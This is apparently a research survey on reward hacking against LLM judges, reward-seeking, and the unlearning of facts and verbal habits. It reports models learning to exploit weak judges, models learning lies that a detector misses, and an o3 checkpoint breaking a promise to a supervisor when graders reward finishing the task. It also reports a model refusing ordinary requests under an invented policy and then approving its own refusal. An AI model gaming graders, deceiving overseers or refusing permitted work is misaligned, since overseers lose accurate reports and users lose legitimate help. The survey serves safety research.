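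| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Every judge became much less reliable. In a similar run with a slightly larger model, the strongest judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Three judges in the table started with almost the same error rate but ended between 76% and 89%, so a test before training doesn't fully predict how far a model can learn to exploit a judge. When Wang rewarded the half-billion-parameter model for correct answers instead, its accuracy stayed at about 32%, so the large drops under the weaker judges seem to come from their rewards rather than the training method.

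Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same problem when a model judged its own answers and trained to prefer those it had accepted. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the approval rate exceeds the accuracy by

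$$(1 - a)f - am$$

Training raised $f$ from 0.65 to 0.91 and barely changed $a$. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, $1 - a$, so a judge can overrate an accurate model only slightly. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy on a related set of problems started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

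Judges do not always become less accurate as a model trains. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on factual questions, most judges agreed with human annotators more often on outputs from after training than on outputs from before. No judge accepted an answer that the humans had rejected, in samples of 100 outputs from each stage. The judges' instructions were adapted from SimpleQA, a benchmark in which the grader compares each answer with a known correct one. Recognizing a reworded fact is much easier when the judge has the correct answer, but for flattery there is usually no such answer to compare with.

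A model can also learn in training to exploit what its judge rates highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings. Some of the smaller judges scored responses immediately, and others reasoned first. Most models trained against the immediate judges eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

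With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's ratings rose too. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it refused ordinary requests, citing a policy it had invented, and then added a note approving its own refusal. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, preferred this model's creative writing to a baseline's about 90% of the time.

This difference was hard to predict from an ordinary test of the judges. On a fixed set of examples, a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

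### Learning what the grader rewards

Even a judge that catches every bad output might not remove the tendency to produce such outputs. A model could behave well in training only because it has learned what the judge checks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores or monitors the model, including any judge.

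While the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model can look exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The first copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The second reads the reverse. They then compare how often the two copies use comprehensions:

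$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the rate of a feature $f$, in this case comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the opposing party prefers its alternative. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The two preferences need to conflict because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

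The method gave sensible results on models with a known tendency to cheat. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports an average gap of 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that another group had trained to cheat for reward. The same kind of training raised the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to only 15.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

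In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents stated the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

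A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that training had nearly eliminated the dishonesty. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalizing misbehavior may only teach a model what is rewarded in particular settings, without changing its preferences. Training on a wider range of cases may not fix this, because a reward-seeking model can do what the grader wants in each of them. But they didn't train against reward-seeking, so this is still a prediction.

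The evidence for the trend itself is also mixed. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests but uncertain for some comparisons on the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

A model could also learn to avoid "tapestry" only when it expects a grader to check. But after release, a developer can search every output for the word with little compute, whereas checking for dishonesty would again require a judge.

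### Varied data and fresh samples

Varied training prompts can improve coverage by bringing out wordings of the behavior that a narrow set would miss, but the developer has to collect the prompts and judge the replies. Variety may also encourage reward-seeking, as it does in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. In that model, the amount of variety needed for reward-seeking to take over follows roughly a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

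Another remedy is to sample again from the updated model during training. This hardly helps in the example with 100 equally rare wordings, where a second batch of 1,000 samples from the updated model would leave about 13 wordings unseen, compared with about 14 if both batches came from the original model. Fresh samples help much more when training has made a rare wording common. A compliment that rises from 0.1% to 5% of outputs will appear about 50 times in the next 1,000 samples. The same reasoning supports penalizing the model's own likely answers during unlearning. Starting a model from partly bad answers, as a method called PEARL does, could also expose failures that ordinary samples rarely contain.

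If the judge is unreliable, covering more forms with fresh samples can make the result worse, because training can reinforce bad answers that the judge misses. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO, which samples new answers continually, with DPO, which learns from a fixed set. When the lie detector caught less than about 75% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time, while models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time. The fixed set gave the DPO models little opportunity to learn lies that the detector would miss.

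A penalty for moving too far from a reference model can limit this search. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak penalty left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. In the most extreme case, these lies all followed one template, which began with "[Responding with caution]" and would be easy to find with a text search. The penalty worked because the reference model was mostly honest. If a developer started with a flattering model, the same penalty would help preserve the flattery.

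### Better judges and several judges

Rewriting an LLM judge's instructions may not help much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer found, without any hints, that certain keywords raised a judge's scores. The most successful of the paper's six attempts to improve a judge of code quality kept the grading criteria unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score. Exact agreement with expert ratings rose by 9.3 percentage points, but only to about 52%.

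Judges that reason before deciding also need more compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each model and another 32 to run its judge, and a full run took about 120 hours. Having the judge compare replies in pairs made training about six times slower on the same hardware.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Zhou formed a panel of judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. If the judges' errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 24% and 47%. The panel was hardly better than its strictest member, which accepted 48% and 57% on its own. Training directly against the panel didn't solve the problem.

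The equivalent for flattery is to penalize a reply if any judge flags it, but this raises the rate of false alarms. Three judges that each flag 5% of honest replies would together flag about 14% if their errors were independent.

Zhou succeeded by making a single judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1.2%, and the share stayed at zero when this judge supplied the training reward. The method requires questions with a definite answer. A judge of flattery could perhaps rate a poem before reading the model's praise of it, but opinions of a poem vary more than answers to an arithmetic problem.

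### Scoring by the worst case over paraphrases

Developers can at least test more strictly for what remains. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if no version of a question gets the model to reveal it. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each question about little-known historical facts. They also asked each paraphrase again after three unrelated questions with answers, which can encourage a model to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response contained the fact, and its judgments closely matched human ones.

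Worst-case scoring raised the measured knowledge of unlearned models by up to 43% compared with asking each question once. On a second set of questions, with nine paraphrases each, the increase was between 6% and 28%. Training on paraphrases didn't guarantee success on this test. All the unlearning methods trained on five paraphrases of each question, yet models still revealed between 0% and 32% of the facts, depending on the method. The test used different paraphrases from those in training, so a model couldn't pass just by learning to refuse the training questions.

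A worst-case score is very sensitive. Suppose a model reveals a fact with probability $q$ each time someone asks, independently of the wording. The probability that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $N = 15$, the chance that at least one attempt recovers the fact is 54%, although the average score is only 5%. This chance rises with the number of attempts, so worst-case scores are comparable only if they use the same number. Judge errors also accumulate. A judge that wrongly detects the fact in 1% of responses would mark about 14% of fully forgotten facts as remembered after 15 attempts.

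For facts that a model should keep, Singh and colleagues instead average over the paraphrases, because a single bad answer could otherwise make the model seem to have lost a fact that it usually gets right. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) also tests forgetting with paraphrases, a judge of meaning and worst-case scoring.

The same test would take more work for flattery, because a developer would need several replies to each version of a request and a reliable judge to assess them. For flattery, the average result may be more useful than the worst case anyway, because an occasional empty compliment does little harm. The worst case matters more for private data or deception, where a single failure can be serious.

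## Unlearning a fact that can be stated in many ways

Facts offer the most controlled test of whether varied wording makes a target hard to remove. Stephen King's birth year is 1947 regardless of how the question is worded, so researchers can change the form of a question or answer and still check whether the model knows the year. Flattery is a less controlled test because rewording a reply can change whether it is flattery.

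The studies below mostly ask for a fact in new ways, and only some also require the model to express it in new tokens. Li and colleagues looked at answers and found that a model trained to forget which language an author writes in still named the language in a shorter sentence.

### One fact in four formats

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT from facts about 200 famous people, which the models had learned in their original training. It has four formats. The first two are ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. The third is multiple choice, which covers the same facts as the blanks but is answered with a letter such as "A". The fourth covers the same facts as the ordinary questions, but the model answers one character at a time, so it can't use the tokens it would normally use for the whole word.

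They tested gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and rejection tuning, which fine-tunes a model to answer questions about a person with a refusal such as "I don't know". They used questions with answers as training data for rejection tuning and DPO, and running text about the person for gradient ascent and NPO. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with figures in parentheses for people the model was supposed to remember.

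| Method | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |

One of the two kinds of failure Ye and colleagues identify is cross-task transfer failure, in which unlearning weakens as the test moves away from the training format. Rejection tuning shows it most clearly, since it trained on questions and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Much of its effect on questions wasn't specific to the forgotten people, because answers about other people also fell by 48%. The model seems to have learned mainly to refuse questions of a certain form.

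Unseen token generalization failure means the model can still give the answer in tokens that training never penalized. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "1947" after text about King, but it doesn't penalize "A". The spelled-out answers are the best evidence, because the question and the fact stay the same and mainly the output tokens change. Gradient ascent lowered ordinary answers by 42% but spelled-out ones by only 15%.

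The multiple-choice figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. If each item has four options, random guessing would still give a probability of 25% after complete forgetting. Llama started at 71%, which leaves about 46 points to remove. Gradient ascent removed 14 points, or 31% of that amount, and rejection tuning removed 4, or 9%. Both methods still did much worse than on fill-in-the-blank items.

Results on Mistral-7B were similar for multiple choice, where gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores for correct answers by only 3% to 4%. On spelled-out answers, NPO lowered scores by 80%, but it also lowered them by 72% for people the model was supposed to remember, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers.

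### Redirecting a concept

Ye and colleagues propose that unlearning should target the model's internal representation of the person, which all these questions have in common. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), changes a single weight matrix so that the model processes the name "Stephen King" as if it were another name, such as "Donald Trump".

Each layer of the model contains a small network whose last matrix, $W$, turns a pattern of activations $k$ into an output $Wk$, which the layer adds to its internal state. ROCR first runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name, which gives $k_f$. It does the same with internal states for both names and takes the difference, $r = h_{\text{Trump}} - h_{\text{King}}$. It then adds to $W$ the matrix

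$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(P k_f)^{\top}}{1 + k_f^{\top} P k_f}$$

Here $P$ removes the part of a vector that overlaps with activations from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia entries. If $P$ removes an activation entirely, $\Delta$ adds nothing and the layer works as before. If $k_f^{\top} P k_f$ is much larger than 1, $\Delta$ adds almost all of $r$ for $k_f$, which moves the internal state from King to Trump. The calculation needs no training and took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

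On Llama, ROCR lowered the correct answer by 71% on questions, 60% on blanks, 24% on multiple choice and 29% on spelled-out answers, beating the four trained methods in every format. It lowered answers about other people by 8% at most. On Mistral, NPO lowered the correct answer on blanks further than ROCR (55% against 45%), but it also lowered answers about other people by 32%, compared with 6% for ROCR.

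Unlearning with ROCR still depends on form, though. The drop on multiple choice was still only a third of the drop on questions, and Llama assigned the right letter a probability of 54%. After correcting for guessing among four options, ROCR removed about 38% of the model's knowledge.

It is also doubtful that redirection counts as forgetting. Unlearning usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. After redirection to Trump, Llama's output named "The Art of the Deal" as King's first published novel and stated that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. A model never trained on text about King would be unlikely to produce either claim. The method replaced true statements with false ones, which could be worse than the original problem for a real person who wants private information removed.

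The facts may also remain in the model, because ROCR changes what happens when the pattern for the name appears but doesn't change the weights in other layers. A question that describes King without naming him might not produce that pattern. Ye and colleagues don't test whether further training restores the original answers.

Another version of ROCR redirects the name to random noise, which is closer to ordinary forgetting because it supplies no false identity. It suppressed the facts slightly less than redirection to a real person. Redirection also worked better with famous people than with obscure ones. Both results suggest that ROCR suppresses facts partly by giving the model competing associations rather than by removing the old ones.

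### Scientific claims

A birth year takes one or a few tokens to state, but a scientific claim can take a whole sentence. For the benchmark in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) extracted 438 claims from 245 papers. These included computer science papers, medical papers and papers that journals had retracted. All of them came from Dolma, a public text collection used to train the OLMo models.

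For each claim, GPT-5 wrote two items in each of four formats: multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason, which asks whether one statement is true and whether another explains it. Paul and colleagues kept the items that OLMo could already answer and divided them into two sets covering the same claims. They trained a model to forget one set and tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claims, its accuracy should fall on both sets.

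The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the material to forget with ordinary training on material to keep. The version of NPO used here also trains on material to keep. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model and papers | Method | Trained items | Other items, same claims | Claims to keep | MMLU |
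|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference | 94 to 58 | 89 to 88 | 91 to 84 | 59 to 56 |
| OLMo, medicine | Gradient difference | 79 to 36 | 66 to 61 | 71 to 74 | 59 to 57 |
| OLMo, retracted (first set) | Gradient difference | 88 to 45 | 85 to 78 | 87 to 86 | 59 to 59 |
| OLMo, retracted (second set) | Gradient difference | 85 to 44 | 88 to 55 | 87 to 68 | 59 to 56 |
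| Llama, medicine | NPO | 72 to 27 | 56 to 15 | 63 to 70 | 65 to 47 |
| Llama, retracted | NPO | 85 to 33 | 76 to 13 | 84 to 66 | 65 to 51 |

In the first three rows, accuracy fell by about 40 points on the trained items and by between 1 and 7 points on the others. In the last three, unlearning also extended to the untrained items, but it did more damage elsewhere. Llama lost 18 points of general knowledge in one case and 14 in the other, so its lower accuracy on the untrained items may partly reflect a weaker model.

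Paul and colleagues also found that unlearning with gradient difference raised OLMo's loss by 2.9 to 7.8 on trained items and by 0.15 to 0.93 on other items about the same claims. In each of the six runs, the increase on the other items was between 4% and 20% of the increase on trained items. Of the results here, this ratio comes closest to measuring the carry-over $k$ from the poem example, although it compares different questions, not different wordings of one reply. In that example, a $k$ of 0.25 still left 28% of replies flattering.

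After OLMo trained on the first computer science set, it got 67% of that set's true-or-false items wrong and none of the second set's. Random answers would be wrong about half the time, so 67% suggests that OLMo had learned to reverse its answers. Paul and colleagues print one claim in full, as a true statement and an altered, false version. If the first set contains all the true statements and the second all the false ones, a model could produce this result just by learning to answer "False" more often. Some of the apparent lack of carry-over would then come from the test.

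The multiple-choice items don't have this problem, and they show even less forgetting. The same model got wrong 15% of the trained items and 6.5% of the others, whereas guessing among four options would produce 75% errors.

The effect may extend to freely written answers, but the evidence is weak. On 50 open-ended questions about the claims, gradient difference lowered the average log-probability of the correct answer by 1.2, which cuts its probability to about 30% of what it was. Paul and colleagues don't report the same measurement for unrelated questions, so general damage to the model could account for part of the drop.

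Claims from rarely cited papers tended to disappear from both sets, while claims from highly cited papers more often survived in the untrained set. Paul and colleagues suggest that models store widely discussed claims in more places. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that facts learned from several paraphrases were slightly easier to unlearn. But a highly cited claim also appears more often in the training data, so citation counts can't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition.

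### Facts in 174 languages

Translation changes nearly every token of a question or answer without changing the fact. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They taught three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) facts about fictional authors in one of 27 languages at a time, then made the models unlearn the facts in the same language.

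A correct answer can have some probability even in a model that never saw the fact, so Skow and colleagues trained a comparison model without the facts to forget. They define the access that remains after unlearning as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average probability of the correct answer. $R$ is 1 if unlearning had no effect and 0 if the model matches one that never learned the fact. The amount removed is $1 - R$. They stopped unlearning once it had removed about 95% of the access in the training language, so that all methods were equally successful there.

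The three methods were gradient difference, SimNPO and RMU. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the material to be forgotten towards a random direction.

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, training language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
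| Removed, question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Left in worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The last two rows are for translated questions with translated answers.

Unlearning transferred well when only the question changed. When the model also had to answer in another language, SimNPO and RMU removed less, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding about unseen tokens. Gradient difference removed 110.5%, which means it made the correct answers less likely than in models that had never seen them. Its good results in other languages are therefore partly due to excessive suppression.

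There was also much less to remove when both question and answer were in another language. Teaching the facts had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the training language, by 0.47 with translated questions, and by only 0.09 with translated questions and answers. Even a small change in probability can be a large percentage of that 0.09 rise.

Averages also hide the languages where a fact survived best. With RMU, the fact stayed most accessible in Russian in 27 of the 70 models in this comparison, and in English in 10. With SimNPO, no language stood out, and those where the fact stayed most accessible included Russian, Chinese, Kannada, Kamba and North Levantine Arabic. A developer who tested only a few common languages could easily miss the one where the fact survived best.

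Unlearning can fail to carry over when a question is written in a different script, even if the language stays the same. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget the answers to Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers always in the usual Hindi script. For a question about one author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi script. Across 318 facts, using the same script in training and testing strengthened the suppression by 6.05 units of log-probability (a factor of about 420) with SimNPO and by 8.26 units with RMU.

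This is a much larger failure than the average for translated questions, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The Hindi models trained for a fixed 100 updates, and the others stopped when they reached the same level of forgetting.

Skow and colleagues also compared types of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO. They counted how often each type gave the correct answer a higher probability than other types did for the same fact. Questions reworded with a modal verb, such as "can" or "could", ranked highest in all three models and gave the higher probability in 68% of comparisons. But this type covered only 28 questions, and its rate was down from 78% before unlearning. The rate rose from about 54% to between 58% and 59% for two other types, one that rearranges a question's clauses and one that changes its form, for example from a question to a request. Unlearning may be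 more likely to miss these two types than the modal-verb type.

The obvious remedy is to unlearn every fact in every language. Skow and colleagues tried this on models that could state the facts in six languages, and compared it with unlearning in English only and in the best set of three languages. They used a judge model to evaluate the answers.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully revealed the fact | Gibberish |
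|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Covering more languages removed more of the facts but made the models more likely to write gibberish. Three well-chosen languages achieved most of the benefit. In one group of languages, the worst set of three left about twice as much access to the facts in the remaining languages as the best set did.

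To choose without testing every set, Skow and colleagues estimate how well unlearning in one language will carry over to another. For a source language $s$ and a target $t$, the score $M_{s \to t}$ is high if the model's internal state for a sentence in $s$ is much closer to the state for its translation in $t$ than to the state for any other sentence in $t$. The simplest version of their method, COVER, picks the set $S$ that maximizes

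$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

where $T$ contains the languages left out. Each left-out language needs only one good match in $S$, so a developer gains little from adding a second source that covers the same targets. This helps to explain why combining the three best individual languages didn't reliably give the best set.

On new facts about fictional authors, a version of COVER that also learned from earlier unlearning runs left 8% to 27% less access in the left-out languages than the average set of three languages did. On real news articles with human translations, the reduction was no more than 6%. Internal similarity therefore predicts some of the carry-over between forms, but less of it outside the artificial data.

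### What remains inside the model

All these tests measure answers, and a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined which words of a question a model relies on. They removed one token $x_i$ at a time from the question $x$ and measured the change in the average log-probability of the answer $y$:

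$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\, y)$$

Researchers scored tokens by how strongly they supported the answer, then checked whether the highest-scoring tokens stayed the same after unlearning. On questions about BBC news articles, they stayed the same in 70% of cases where the model still answered correctly and in 35% of cases where it no longer did. On questions about hazardous biology, the difference was smaller, at 24% and 18%, possibly because the questions were multiple choice. Unlearning seems to have disrupted the link between the question and the answer, at least for the news questions.

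With the weights unchanged, different prompts restored an average of 51% of the supposedly forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. Zhang and colleagues tried many prompts for each question, so some of these answers may be lucky guesses. But guessing is unlikely to account for half of them, which means much of the information must still have been in the model.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) explains how information can stay in a model without affecting its outputs. A model computes its logits from its last internal state $h$ as $z = Wh + b$. Suppose each fact shifts $h$ by a different amount along some direction $u$. The logits then change by a multiple of $Wu$. If all entries of $Wu$ are equal, the logits rise or fall together and the softmax cancels the change, so the information remains in $h$ but doesn't affect the output.

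They turn this into two bounds. Let $S$ be the fact, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Let $\mu$ be the average shift along $u$ for each fact, $\tau^2$ the variance of random noise in that direction, and $\varepsilon$ the furthest that any entry of $Wu$ lies from a common value. Then

$$I(S; h) \ge \frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu)$$

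Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $N(\mu)$ equals the variance of $\mu$ if $\mu$ is normally distributed. For a normal $\mu$ with variance 3, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the internal state carries at least 0.69 nats (one bit) of information about the fact, while the next token reveals at most 0.0003 nats.

The result shows that a model can suppress a fact without erasing it, but not that unlearning causes this. The first bound also requires $\mu$ to vary continuously. With a finite list of facts, $N(\mu)$ would be zero and the bound would guarantee nothing.

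To find out what happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to read information from another model's internal states. Each probe was a new output layer that replaced the model's own. They trained a separate probe for each layer they examined, using 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, and tested it on the other 20%.

Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. When asked for the year after unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe on a layer near the end produced 2005. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model answered 2000, and the probe again produced 2005. Across fictional authors, news and hazardous biology, probes generally recovered more information than the models' answers contained. RMU had looked better than NPO and SimNPO on multiple-choice questions about biology, but probes recovered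 more from the model's internal states after RMU than after the other two methods.

A trained probe can recover an answer from the internal states even if the model doesn't use that information. The probe may also have learned some of the answer during its own training. For a model such as Llama-2-7B, a new output layer has about 130 million weights, which can learn what typical answers look like. If the questions were divided at random, the probe could also have learned about each fictional author from other questions on the same person. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report the natural control, a probe on a model that never learned the facts, so the difference between their probes and the models' own answers may overstate how much information remained.

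A probe's failure to find anything is even harder to interpret, because the probe may have been too weak, undertrained or applied to the wrong layer.

Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains a model against probes. Probes on several layers learn to recover the forgotten text, and the model learns to make their task harder:

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\right]$$

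The first term is the NPO loss, and the second is the ordinary training loss on material the model should keep. The third is the average loss of the best available probes $\phi^*$ on the chosen layers $L$. It has a minus sign, so the total loss falls when the probes do badly. PARS added about two hours of training in each experiment and used 15% to 50% more GPU memory.

A PARS model's good results against probes are weak evidence of erasure, because it was trained against probes of the same kind. It could have learned to store the facts in a form that those probes don't detect, much as a model can learn lies that its judge doesn't detect. Most of the facts could still come out when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question about fictional authors. The leakage score was 73.7 for PARS, 75.9 for NPO and 84.3 for the original model.

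### How quickly facts return

Further training is a test that doesn't depend on a particular probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. For news articles, each step used four examples, so the models were trained on at most 300 examples.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. The text score measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original wording, and the fact score measures how many of the right keywords appear in its answers to questions about the news. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

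| Method | Text after unlearning | Text after relearning | Facts after unlearning | Facts after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 for text and 63.7 for facts. Both scores concern the same collection of news, so comparing them is close to directly comparing fixed strings with content that can take many forms. NPO, SAM and PARS nearly eliminated the exact text but lowered the fact score only to between 40 and 42. The score for news facts the model should have kept also fell, from 55.2 to about 42, so the drop wasn't specific to the facts it was meant to forget.

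The two scores have different scales, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. A text score of zero also probably means the model has stopped writing sensible continuations, since any sensible continuation of a news article should share a few common words with the real one.

Relearning brought back the exact text much faster than the facts. NPO's text score rose by 41 points and its fact score by 9, though there was less to recover of the facts because unlearning had removed less of them. In this experiment, the fixed strings were easier to suppress than the facts, but the suppression was less durable.

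Scores after relearning can reflect both recovered knowledge and new learning. Two methods ended with text scores above 70, well above the original model's 56.3, so the 75 relearning steps must have taught the models something beyond what unlearning had hidden. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the same 75 steps to a model that had never seen the articles. If that model scored nearly as high, the relearning scores would be little evidence of what had survived unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't include this comparison.

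PARS resisted relearning best on the news. Its scores after relearning were 35% lower than SAM's for text and 10% lower for facts, although the paper's text gives the differences as 61% and 19%. On fictional authors, PARS began with a lower score than NPO, 13.0 against 18.6, but both scored 20.4 after relearning. The original model had scored only 26.7, so 75 steps of relearning restored slightly more than half of the score lost under PARS and about a fifth of the score lost under NPO.

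## Rhetorical templates and verbal habits

The template "It's not X, it's Y" has a recognizable form but can be about anything, so a researcher can't search for specific content as they could with a birth year. Habits like this fall between a banned word and a trait such as flattery in how easy they are to search for. Some are almost as easy to find as the word "tapestry", but others are harder to find than they seem.

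### What a search formula finds

Suppose a developer searches for the template with this regular expression:

`not [^.?!]+, (it's|but)`

The pattern matches the word "not", then any text within the same sentence, then a comma followed by "it's" or "but". The table shows the pattern applied to nine wordings of one claim, some adapted from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), a study of the template in Italian and English.

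| Sentence | Match? |
|---|---|
| It's not a course, it's a journey. | Yes |
| It's not only a course, but a journey. | Yes |
| It isn't a course, it's a journey. | No |
| This is not a course. It is a journey. | No |
| A course? No. A journey. | No |
| It's a journey, not a course. | No |
| It's a journey rather than a course. | No |
| It's less like a course and more like a journey. | No |
| You may call it a course. I call it a journey. | No |

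More expressions would catch more of these sentences, but the last one contains no negation and no fixed phrase to search for.

The expression also catches sentences it shouldn't. "The library is not open on Sundays, but the café is" matches, although it only gives opening hours. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Mandarin version of the template, gives a harder example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". This is a useful correction if a user has just reported that a faster CPU didn't help, but if nobody has mentioned the CPU, it corrects a mistake nobody made. The string is the same in both cases, so a search of the sentence alone can't tell them apart.

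Boggia checked an Italian detector for the template against hand-labeled passages. In model-written text, 82% of its matches were real examples, compared with only 17% in human text. It also missed about half of the real examples. Its matches are more often correct in model text because models use the template in its standard form, while people more often use the same words for ordinary contrasts.

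This makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a detector finds 100 matches in a model's text, of which 82 are the template and 18 are ordinary contrasts. If training removed exactly those 82, the detector would still find 18. A developer who kept training until it found none would also remove the ordinary contrasts.

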